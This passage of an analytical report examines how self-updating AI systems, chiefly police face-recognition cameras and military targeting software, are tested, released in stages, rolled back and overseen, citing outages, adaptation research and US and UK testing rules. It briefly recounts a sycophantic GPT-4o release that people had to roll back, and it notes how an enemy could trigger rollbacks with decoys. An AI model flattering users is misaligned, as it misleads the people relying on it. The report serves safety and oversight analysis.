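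There is some evidence that organisations are rushing patches. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and banks. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites a congressional official who said that organisations were trying to push through many patches at once. But the fact-checking site Crosscheck, in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), finds that the report of what banks and the NSA told Congress relied on three anonymous sources, and that official explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it.

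None of these accounts shows that the banks or the NSA skipped staged release. An organisation can test a patch too little and still release it in stages.

Microsoft's outage is better documented. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect on servers that carry traffic for its email service. It caused failures when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Haste does not explain the outage well, because a fix to those servers had started rolling out more than three months before Microsoft saw any effect, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). A canary lasting a few weeks would have passed the fix unless engineers had deliberately recreated that combination of conditions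 on the canary servers.

Staging a security patch leaves the last machines to receive it open to attack for longer. In early 2018, Azure had to patch the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws on millions of machines. It released the patch quickly and tuned Gandalf to miss as few faults as possible. This produced more false alarms, but Microsoft had enough engineers to investigate them all.

### What it costs to detect wrongful stops

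When a Netflix canary fails, some viewers wait longer for a film. When a police canary fails, officers may detain the wrong people. Suppose the incumbent leads to one wrongful detention, or wrongful stop, per 1,000 alerts, and the force wants to know whether the candidate leads to two. It uses a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each group needs about

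n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

alerts, where 7.85 follows from the chosen 5 and 80 percent. For rates of 0.001 and 0.002, n is about 23,500. If the candidate really is twice as bad, officers will wrongly stop about 47 people in the canary group, roughly twice as many as in the control group. Even then, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

The camera network sends about 190 alerts a day. The test would take eight months if half the cameras ran the candidate and half the incumbent, and 17 years if only one camera in fifty ran the candidate. A force that releases a new network every week can't use this test to approve each one.

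Testing for rarer errors takes longer but harms just as many people. When p₁ is small and the candidate doubles it, the formula reduces to about 23.5/p₁ alerts per group. The candidate's error rate is 2p₁, so it again makes about 47 errors during the test. No army could justify testing for a doubling in a weapon that kills the wrong person once in a million uses, because the test would take 23.5 million uses in each group and a new version with the doubled rate would kill about 47 people by mistake.

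A canary can still catch much larger failures while harming fewer people. Suppose the force withdraws the candidate if it causes five wrongful stops within its first 1,000 alerts. A candidate that causes ten per 1,000 would fail this test about 97 percent of the time, after harming five people. One that is no worse than the incumbent would fail less than 1 percent of the time. But a candidate that doubles the incumbent's rate would fail only about 5 percent of the time, so this rule mostly protects against very large increases in wrongful stops.

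### Who gets the new version first

If a police chief started the canary in a poor district where people rarely complain, the risk would fall on people with little power to object, and the lack of complaints would make the candidate look safer than it is. The chief could instead choose a district where earlier canaries went well, but Davidovič and Beyer warn that engineers who always test in the location with the fewest problems learn less about the others. Azure's practice of starting with light traffic limits the harm from an early failure but delays the discovery of faults that appear only under heavy load.

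Drawing cameras at random within every district spreads the risk and gives a fairer sample, but harm to small groups is still hard to detect. If a minority accounts for 10 percent of alerts, the force needs about 235,000 alerts in each half of the test to detect a doubling of wrongful stops within that minority. Consent is also a problem, because people who need to walk down a street can't realistically opt out of its cameras, whereas OpenAI planned to let interested users opt in to early versions of its models.

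The two groups can also affect each other. If the same officers answer alerts from both groups and extra alerts from the candidate make them rush, wrongful stops rise in the control group too, and the comparison understates the harm. If officers arrest a wanted man after a canary alert, he can't walk past a control camera the next day, so the incumbent may find fewer people than it would have alone.

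The force can reduce this interference by assigning whole districts, each with its own officers, to one version or the other. But alerts within a district share officers and lighting, so their outcomes tend to be similar and each alert adds less information. Suppose each district supplies 1,175 alerts, and 20 districts per group would be enough if outcomes were independent. A correlation of only 0.001 between outcomes within a district multiplies the required number by 1 + 1,174 × 0.001, or about 2.2. Each group then needs more than 40 districts, and few cities have that many.

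### Decline too slow for a canary

Lindon and colleagues mention a strong concern that small losses will accumulate across releases, as the slack in a release gate does. If each weekly candidate causes 2 percent more wrongful stops than the last, the rate rises over a year from 1 to 2.8 per 1,000 alerts. A canary would need nearly 40 million alerts in each group to detect one of those weekly increases, so every candidate would almost certainly pass.

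As with a release gate, the force could also compare each candidate with the first approved version by keeping some cameras on that version all year. Distinguishing a rate of 2.8 from a rate of 1 takes only about 9,200 alerts in each group. However, the people who pass those cameras would be subject to an old network, and if both versions deteriorate together, the comparison will show little difference.

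An absolute limit covers that case. The force might suspend automatic releases whenever wrongful stops exceed 1.5 per 1,000 alerts over six months. The network sends about 34,600 alerts in that time, so the limit is about 52 wrongful stops. If the rate has stayed at 1 per 1,000, the expected number is about 35.

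## Automatic rollback

Some bad versions will pass every test before release, so a self-maintaining system also needs a way to return to an earlier version. Automatic rollback works only if monitoring detects the fault, the stored copy is sound, and the earlier version is still compatible with the current data and software. Even then, it helps only with harm that stops or that someone can repair once the earlier version is restored.

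### A trigger that fires late or never

Automatic rollback responds only to problems that its trigger measures. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so people had to notice the problem and start the rollback themselves.

A trigger that measures the right thing can still fail if it compares the result with the wrong standard. In the robot study described earlier, rollback fired when performance fell more than 15 percent below the median of the previous three rounds. If a system loses 5 percent of its performance every round, it stays 9.75 percent below that median and the trigger never fires, even though the system has lost 40 percent of its performance after ten rounds. A fixed minimum score would catch this decline.

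A rollback trigger that counts rare harms is slow to fire. Suppose the force rolls back a network at its fifth wrongful stop, and the cameras send 190 alerts a day. A network that causes ten wrongful stops per 1,000 alerts will reach the limit in two or three days. One that causes two per 1,000, twice the normal rate, will take about 13 days, and by then the weekly cycle will have replaced it. The force can react faster to cruder signals, such as the number of alerts. If the cameras suddenly send 80 alerts an hour instead of eight, software can restore the old network before anyone knows which alerts were wrong.

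### A bad copy marked as good

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that routes internet traffic to customers' websites through more than 210 sites around the world. Customers change their settings constantly and expect each change to take effect everywhere within minutes. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how Microsoft released these changes in stages. A change moved to the next stage only if the servers stayed within strict limits on errors and delays. Once it had reached every site, the system saved the result as the last known good configuration for automatic rollback.

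On 29 October 2025, a series of changes passed through two different versions of Microsoft's control software and produced settings data that the servers could not handle safely. The servers loaded the data and passed their health checks, but the fault lay in a later step, when each server's main process cleared the old settings in the background. By the time the servers began to crash, the bad data had spread worldwide and overwritten the last known good copy, so restoring that copy would have reinstalled the fault.

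The outage lasted from 15:41 UTC until just after midnight, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reported that it disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. An independent analysis, *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure and Global Service Disruption*, says that engineers had to edit the stored copy by hand because they could not simply return to an earlier one.

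The servers then took about 4.5 hours to reload. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in a follow-up, *Azure Front Door*, that each server kept a local store of processed settings, which should have allowed a restart in about an hour. A defect in the recovery software discarded that store, so the servers had to reprocess the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers.

Microsoft blocked customers' changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. Servers now finish all the risky processing before they report themselves healthy, so a fault of this kind shows up within ten seconds at each stage of a rollout. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits between them. A change that used to reach every site in five to ten minutes took about 45 minutes after the outage and about 20 by March 2026. If a server's main process crashes, the processes that handle customers'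 traffic keep running on the old settings. Engineers can return to any earlier stored configuration with one click, and some critical Microsoft services can run on a day-old configuration.

Each server also has what Microsoft calls a Food Taster, a separate process that loads every change first and handles no customer traffic. In a January 2026 drill, engineers sent it faulty settings. It crashed as intended, and the system stopped the update in about five seconds without affecting customers.

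These measures still depend on people using them. On 9 October, three weeks before the large outage, Microsoft's protection system blocked another bad change. Engineers then bypassed the system during a manual cleanup, and the change caused failures in Europe and Africa.

The camera force would repeat Microsoft's mistake if it marked each network as good on the day it passed the release gate. A wrongful stop may take weeks to be discovered, so the force should mark a network as good only after it has been in service for a comparable time. Slow decline is another reason to keep older copies. If the network has lost half a percent of its correct answers every week for ten weeks, restoring last week's copy recovers only the latest half percent. Engineers could keep the first approved network and one from each month, and test them all on fresh cases before choosing which to restore.

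### No copy at all

If retraining overwrites the old network, software has to undo the change by training or editing again. Wang and Qi tested how well this works in their study of Uniphore's agent platform. They changed the written instructions of an agent that handles simulated airline bookings, undid the change, and counted the tasks that had the same outcome as before. Both the agent and the simulated customers behave somewhat randomly, so two runs of the unchanged agent agreed on only 95 percent of tasks, which is the noise floor for the comparison.

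When the researchers restored the saved instructions, agreement was again 95 percent, as expected from identical text. They then hid the old instructions and asked an AI optimiser to write new ones that would undo the change. Its three attempts agreed with the original on 75, 83 and 90 percent of tasks. Together, they were 16 points below the 98 percent noise floor for that set of tasks. The three attempts were close rewrites of one another, so they test only one kind of undo. The platform's gate also rejected all three, so in practice the change would have stayed in place.

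### An old version that no longer fits

A sound copy can still fail if its surroundings have changed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes an expensive example at the stockbroker Knight Capital.

Knight had written new code for its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

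In late July technicians installed the new code on the servers in stages, but they missed one of the eight and nobody checked their work. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The old software on those servers had not changed, but incoming orders now carried the flag, so it started to run Power Peg too. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. The SEC says the attempted rollback made the problem worse, but does not say how much of the loss it caused.

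Knight would have needed to roll back both the code and its use of the flag. The cameras have a similar weakness. If a new network has recalculated the numbers that describe the photographs of wanted people, the old network cannot use them and may miss nearly everyone or match people at random. Each stored network therefore needs its own copy of the wanted list's numbers, with names and warrants kept up to date. Engineers should also practise restoring the old networks, since an untested backup may fail for reasons like these.

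### Stopping instead of going back

Knight's staff would have done better to disconnect the router. Halting a system requires only evidence that something is badly wrong, whereas rolling it back also requires identifying which change caused the fault and which version is free of it.

That evidence was available before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but reaching the limit did not stop any orders. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

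A halt is the safer choice when it is tolerable for the system to do nothing. If the police switch off face matching for a day, some wanted people will walk past the cameras, but officers can still look for them in other ways. But an air-defence crew that halts its system during an attack may let a missile through. The people in charge should decide in advance which faults call for a halt, and who or what can order one.

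They can also freeze a system, keeping the current version in service but accepting no more changes, as Microsoft did after its outage. For the cameras, a freeze makes sense if engineers find that the training log is contaminated but this week's network still works well. It stops the next bad update while they clean the log.

### Resets on a schedule

Software can also restore the original version at regular intervals, without waiting for a trigger. The best evidence for this comes from image recognisers that adapt to unlabelled images while in use. Many of them adapt by increasing the confidence scores of their own answers, much as the camera network learns from its own matches.

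Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such recognisers on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of distortion, such as blur or noise, gradually gave way to another. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a recogniser that never adapted. The researchers' own method, RDumb, simply returned the recogniser to its original state after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. These were some of the average accuracies, in percent:

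| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent: adapts with no safeguard | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA: restores 0.1% of its settings at each step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA: penalises distance from the original | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb: restores everything every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Resets worked because the recogniser adapted quickly and decayed slowly. It reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so each reset caused only a short period of poor performance. The interval between resets mattered little as long as it was not too short. In a separate test, accuracy was 46.7 percent with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4 percent with one every 2,000, but only 42.1 percent with one every 125.

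Later work improved on the fixed schedule. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, note that a full reset discards useful learning as well as errors, and may come when nothing is wrong. Recognisers that are about to fail tend to give the same few answers to every picture, so the researchers' software resets when the answers become more concentrated than their running average. It restores only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage tends to begin.

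On the hard stream, a method called ROID had an accuracy of 12.5 percent by itself, 15.4 percent with scheduled resets and 22.2 percent with Lim and colleagues' resets. In a version of that stream with unpredictably timed distortions, scheduled resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5 to 16.0 percent, while Lim and colleagues' resets raised it to 21.6 percent.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a different safeguard, in which the adapting recogniser (the student) learns from a steadier copy of itself (the teacher). The teacher is usually a slow-moving average of the student's past states. If each update keeps a share β of the old teacher, the original's weight in the average after n updates is

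βⁿ.

With the common setting β = 0.999, the original model's weight in the teacher falls to 37 percent after 1,000 updates and below 1 percent after 5,000. The teacher gradually absorbs the student's errors and passes them back to the student. In one test on a long sequence of distorted images, a student with a moving teacher scored 7.9 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for a recogniser that never adapted. When the researchers froze the original teacher, the student scored 31.3 percent. Slowing the teacher's updates with β = 0.9999 only postponed the problem. At that setting, one method beat the frozen teacher when the sequence ran 20 times but fell well below it when the sequence ran 100 times.

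In all these experiments, the original model had learned from correct labels, and the right answers never changed. A scheduled reset of the camera network would remove the errors it had taught itself, but also what it had learned about masks or new street lamps, which could take months to relearn from weekly logs. A reset would also restore any aims a system's makers had built into it, which might appeal to a regime that wants its machines to stay obedient.

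### Restoring the data along with the model

Restoring an earlier version of a network is not enough if it is then retrained on the faulty version's log. Suppose a police force's face-recognition network spends a week logging a passer-by under a wanted man's name. If the force restores the old network but retrains it on that week's log, the mistake returns. A full rollback therefore also removes the matches that the faulty network logged.

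*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that makes rollback easier. An AI agent examines the failures of a small language model in service, builds a training set to correct them, and trains a new version. It always starts from the same base model, not the last retrained version, so the current training set determines what the model learns. The agent can therefore return to earlier behaviour by going back to an earlier training set. If a new version does worse, the agent's rule is to go back immediately instead of adding more fixes, because such loops mainly get stuck when each fix causes new failures.

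In one case, a model that sorted users' requests by purpose had made 453 errors. The agent's first retrained version corrected 450 of them, or 99.3 percent. The agent then added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining errors, but the score fell to 98.5 percent, so the agent returned to the first version. The difference is about four requests and could be chance, but the agent lost almost nothing by going back. The rollback happened before release, so no user encountered the worse version.

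Atreja and colleagues also simulated the system's use over three periods in which a growing share of the logged data was misleading. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 75.9 to 81.2 percent under the agent, but fell from 71.6 to 64.7 percent under a simple process that retrained on all the data and always released the result. This comparison can't show how much rollback contributed, because the agent also removed the misleading examples. Accuracy under the agent could not fall in any case, because the system kept the old version whenever a new one scored lower on the same test.

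The agent's gate allows at most two new errors on cases the model used to get right. It checks the current test set and the one from the previous version. Atreja and colleagues say this prevents performance from ever declining across updates, but two new errors in every round could add up once older test sets drop out of the comparison.

### When a change may go live without a person

Rolling back a change does not undo what the system did while the change was active. Wang and Qi measured this effect by running the airline agent on 50 tasks with each of three approved changes. Outcomes changed on 24, 28 and 24 percent of tasks. Random variation accounted for 8 percentage points, so the approved changes themselves altered about 17 percent of outcomes on average.

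Of the 38 altered outcomes, 20 went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success. The average success rate therefore hardly changed, and a rollback trigger based on it would not have fired, even though the outcome changed for about one task in six.

From these results and their work on verifiers, Wang and Qi derive a rule for changes that no person approves. The platform must have kept the old version, so that it can undo the change without new approval, and it must have measured its verifier and found it strong enough for the harm a bad change could do. If either condition is unmet or unmeasured, the platform refuses the change and records the reason, so that a person can decide. Both conditions are necessary because even a strong verifier's occasional mistakes would be permanent without the old version, and a platform with a weak verifier would keep installing and removing bad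 changes.

Uniphore's platform lets software change an agent's instructions, tool definitions and skills under this rule. A person must approve retrained models, even though the platform keeps the old ones, because the AI judge that checks the new models can fail without reporting an error. The camera network's weekly update would also need this approval. Wang and Qi applied the rule to a single platform after they had built it, and tested the rule from start to finish only on changes to instructions.

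The rule also has a gap that matters for police and armies, because it covers whether the software can return to its earlier state but not what happens to the people it has affected. A camera network with a stored copy and a strong verifier would qualify no matter how many wrongful arrests it caused. Wang and Qi acknowledge that a platform must separately track real side effects, such as a refund it has paid out. A police force could also require an officer to confirm a person's identity by other means before detaining them, which would turn some wrongful arrests into short delays.

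### Rollback after the use of force

If officers detain a man on Monday because of a faulty network's alert, restoring last week's network on Tuesday does not release him. To find him, the force needs to have recorded which version produced each alert. If the faulty network ran for five days at 190 alerts a day, somebody has to review about 950 alerts, free anyone held by mistake, and correct the records. A man who has spent a weekend in a cell may already have lost his job. If a weapon has killed the wrong person, a review can establish what happened and perhaps prevent another death, but rollback cannot reverse the first.

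The restored version may also no longer suit current conditions. A network from before the pandemic would have been a poor replacement in the summer of 2020, even if it had been reliable in January. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the stored version in shadow alongside the current one, so they know how it performs before they need it. The extra computing is expensive, but there may be no time to test in an emergency.

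In war, a rollback can also help the enemy. If an army returns to last month's targeting software, the enemy has had a month to learn which decoys fool it, and may have captured a copy. An enemy who knows what triggers a rollback could cause one, for example by putting out decoys that raise the new version's error rate until the safeguard reinstalls the version the enemy has learned to beat. The army could require a person to approve each rollback, but then a faulty version would stay in use until someone decided.

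## How armed forces and police test systems that change in service

The United States publishes detailed rules for testing weapons whose software changes in service, but very little about the test results. British police began using face recognition without a law written for it, though a government laboratory has published error rates for the software they use.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

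The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before they enter service.

A weapon has to pass an operational test, a trial under realistic conditions. Any later change requires new testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers use automated tools where they can and look for new operating states. If an update allowed a drone that could only track vehicles to attack them too, testers would have to test the new behaviour separately. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require a new operational test of the whole system.

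The weapon also needs new approval from the senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. This rule should stop small updates from adding up to a large unreviewed change, as a release gate does when it compares each candidate with the first approved version. But the directive does not define "substantially", and somebody has to keep measuring the difference.

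The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, or to supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. The testing rules still apply in all these cases, but the directive does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed platforms.

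As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered a new update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The requirements above come from the 2023 text, and an update could change them.

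### A sealed test set in the Pentagon's manual

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives more specific rules for AI. It divides a system's data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers withhold the fourth, independent set from the developers. It contains no cases from the other three, includes unfamiliar conditions and should grow over time.

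On paper, this is a sealed reference set with fresh samples. The service's test agency withholds the data, and a "trusted agent" helps build and maintain the set. The programme manager, whose job includes getting the system into service, appoints this agent together with the testers. The manual sets no minimum number of cases and does not specify how many people should guard them. Each programme's plans must state how often the model is retrained, which regression tests follow, and how the test set will grow.

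Testers must also help detect data drift and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and rollback to earlier versions. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that used reinforcement learning would still need the directive's tests, but the manual would not require a sealed set for it.

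The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing, from early simulation until after the armed forces have accepted the system. Testers can combine live trials with simulated ones, which lets them repeat dangerous situations cheaply whenever the software changes. They can also maintain an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use, though the guidebook warns that this takes a lot of time and money. The guidebook is only advice, and there is little public information on how many weapon programmes keep a sealed reference set or whether one has ever blocked an update.

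### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Under the directive, one office, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, directs much of the testing after an update. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts had been filled.

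GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped the work of the contractor that managed it. The choice of who stores a reference set can therefore matter as much as who labels it.

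By January 2026 the office had 45 posts, according to GAO's figures. The number of weapon programmes it oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged with others or ended. That still left about 3.8 programmes per post, up from 2.1 before the cuts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office lost its directorate for emerging technologies but gained new units for cyber and space.

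The office has the least oversight of programmes that take a fast route into service, which skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes. The directive requires testing on every route, but staff told GAO that the armed services could use the fast route to avoid some operational tests.

Hegseth has argued for accepting this kind of risk, saying in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Slow testing also endangers troops when it makes them wait years for a better weapon. GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults but, as Military Times points out, did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one.

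Such a case would now be harder for outsiders to find. As of May 2026, the office had not sent Congress a required report on how the cuts affected its testing. In an August letter to Hegseth, critics in Congress complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, and asked the Pentagon to restore them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

### Retraining mine-hunting drones in six days

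The US Navy uses underwater drones to look for mines, and their recognition software needs frequent updates. The seabed of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, an official at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit says on a page from Latent AI, one of the Navy's suppliers. Enemies also change their tactics. Retraining and updating the software used to take up to six months.

Project AMMO began in 2022 to shorten the time the Navy needs to update target recognition models for its uncrewed underwater vehicles. Five companies supplied tools for managing and updating the models, while developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the models, ExecutiveBiz reports. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut the time for an update from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining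 Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

Domino, another supplier, reports in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* that the time needed to retrain a model fell from 12 months to 6 days, and the time needed to install one on the drones fell from 6 months to 6 days. In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal with Domino for software to detect mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*.

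These figures measure speed, but a six-day-old model could be worse than a six-month-old one. Much less has been published about whether the retrained models find more mines, who holds the test images, and who can refuse an update.

A test set also stops giving reliable results sooner when models are updated more often. Suppose the Navy wants to measure each model's accuracy to within five percentage points, with one chance in 10,000 of a misleading result over the year, and the developers see whether each model passes. By the worst-case formula for repeated tests, the Navy needs about 2,100 labelled sonar images for two updates a year and about 10,300 for one update every six days, or about 61 a year. If the enemy has just started using a new mine, the Navy may have only a few images of it.

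Divers have no reason to check objects that mine-detection software doesn't flag, so testers would need to lay dummy mines in known positions and count how many each new model misses.

The directive probably doesn't apply to these drones if they carry no weapons, but the manual for AI systems does. CSIS proposes updating the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the chain of software that leads to an attack. Under that definition, a target-recognition model could need the directive's tests even if it runs on an unarmed machine.

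### Battlefield data in Ukraine and China

Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews, had stored two million hours of footage. In January 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, opened a data room built with the American company Palantir, where developers can train and test models on real images of targets such as Shahed attack drones.

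Such a collection could supply an excellent reference set if someone carefully labelled part of it and kept that part from the developers. Little public evidence exists on whether anyone does this, how many people check the labels, or what happens when an updated model fails. The footage also has gaps, since a video of a strike may not show who was inside the vehicle.

Evidence about China comes mostly from what its experts write. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts worried that the Chinese military lacked suitable data and adequate ways to test AI. These experts had little reason to exaggerate their own side's weaknesses in public, so their concerns are informative, but the concerns don't show how any particular weapon is tested.

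### NIST's closed tests of face recognition

NIST runs an ongoing test of face-recognition software on pictures that developers never see. A developer sends NIST a compiled program that follows a standard interface. NIST runs it on its own computers, compares its answers with the known identities, and publishes the error rates. For one-to-one matching, a developer can submit a new algorithm only once every four months, which limits how much developers can learn about the hidden pictures from their scores.

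Testing doesn't need a large staff. Three people wrote each of NIST's mask reports, which covered dozens of algorithms. Few police forces could have done NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects themselves. It used more than 18 million photographs and found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

NIST can't stop a company from releasing a new version. Companies take part in its tests voluntarily, and a police force may buy a version that NIST has never tested. The force may also use the software with worse pictures or a different threshold than NIST did. A camera network that retrained itself every week would produce about 17 new versions between one permitted submission to NIST and the next.

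### The National Physical Laboratory and British police

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, test their software.

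*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), Tony Mansfield's report for the NPL, describes a trial with about 400 volunteers. At a match threshold of 0.60, the live system recognised 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at 0.60. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly flagged Black people more often than others.

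The Metropolitan Police later raised its threshold to 0.64. In its annual report for the year to September 2025, it counted ten false alerts among about three million faces. Eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate the difference between groups precisely, but an imbalance that large is a good reason to run another controlled test.

A second NPL test, published in December 2025, examined different software, which police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face after a crime. The NPL measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At a low threshold, the results were:

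| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The Guardian reported that month that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024. They raised the threshold to reduce it, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. A month later they reversed the decision because forces complained that they were losing leads. The police decided whether to act on the bias that the NPL could measure. The case also shows that changing a threshold can greatly alter a system's results without retraining.

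The Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and would try it out in early 2026. It asked the police inspectorate to review the use of face recognition and opened a public consultation on new legislation. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced plans to increase the number of live face-recognition vans from 10 to 50.

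Both NPL tests covered fixed versions of the software, so they did not measure how a network would perform after months of retraining on its own matches. The police would need new tests after each substantial update.

### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme for medical device software that changes after approval. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release changes that the plan covers without a new application.

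Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner if the software still detects at least 95 percent of strokes on a separate test set. If a retrained version detects only 93 percent, the company must not release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it needs a new authorisation, however well the new version performs.

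A plan for the police cameras could allow weekly retraining on new pictures but forbid alerts for "suspicious behaviour". It would specify the number of test pairs, the largest acceptable loss for each group of people, and the threshold for an alert. Police leaders who wanted to lower that threshold to get more leads would have to apply for permission and show how the change affected false matches.

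The manufacturer, not the FDA, normally collects the test data, measures each new version and keeps the records, which FDA inspectors can examine. The results of individual updates often stay in the company's files, so outsiders can know what a plan requires without knowing how well the company follows it. A police scheme could rely less on the developer by having a laboratory such as the NPL hold the sealed pictures and block any version that fails.

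## Whether a small trusted group is enough

NIST's mask reports, each written by three people, suggest that a few people can run the tests for a large system. Producing the correct answers for those tests takes much more work, and the amount depends mainly on how small a decline the group has to detect.

### The hours of labelling

With weekly releases and a new reference set after every 32 tests, the camera force needs about 1.6 sets a year. If three labellers each spend a minute on every pair, labelling enough pairs to measure accuracy to within five points takes them about 510 hours a year combined, less than a third of one full-time job. Measuring to within one point takes 12,750 hours a year, or seven people working full time.

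Those figures cover a single overall score. A careful force would also score groups and conditions separately, with enough pairs for each. The table assumes 1,800 working hours a year. It also includes the extra pairs needed to keep the total risk of a misleading score at one in 10,000 per set. This adds 8 percent to each group's pairs when there are 12 scores and 15 percent when there are 120.

| What the force scores separately | Five-point tolerance | One-point tolerance |
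|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 510 hours (0.3 people) | 12,750 hours (7 people) |
| Six groups of people, by day and by night | 6,600 hours (4 people) | 165,000 hours (92 people) |
| The same 12 scores in each of ten districts | 70,500 hours (39 people) | 1.76 million hours (980 people) |

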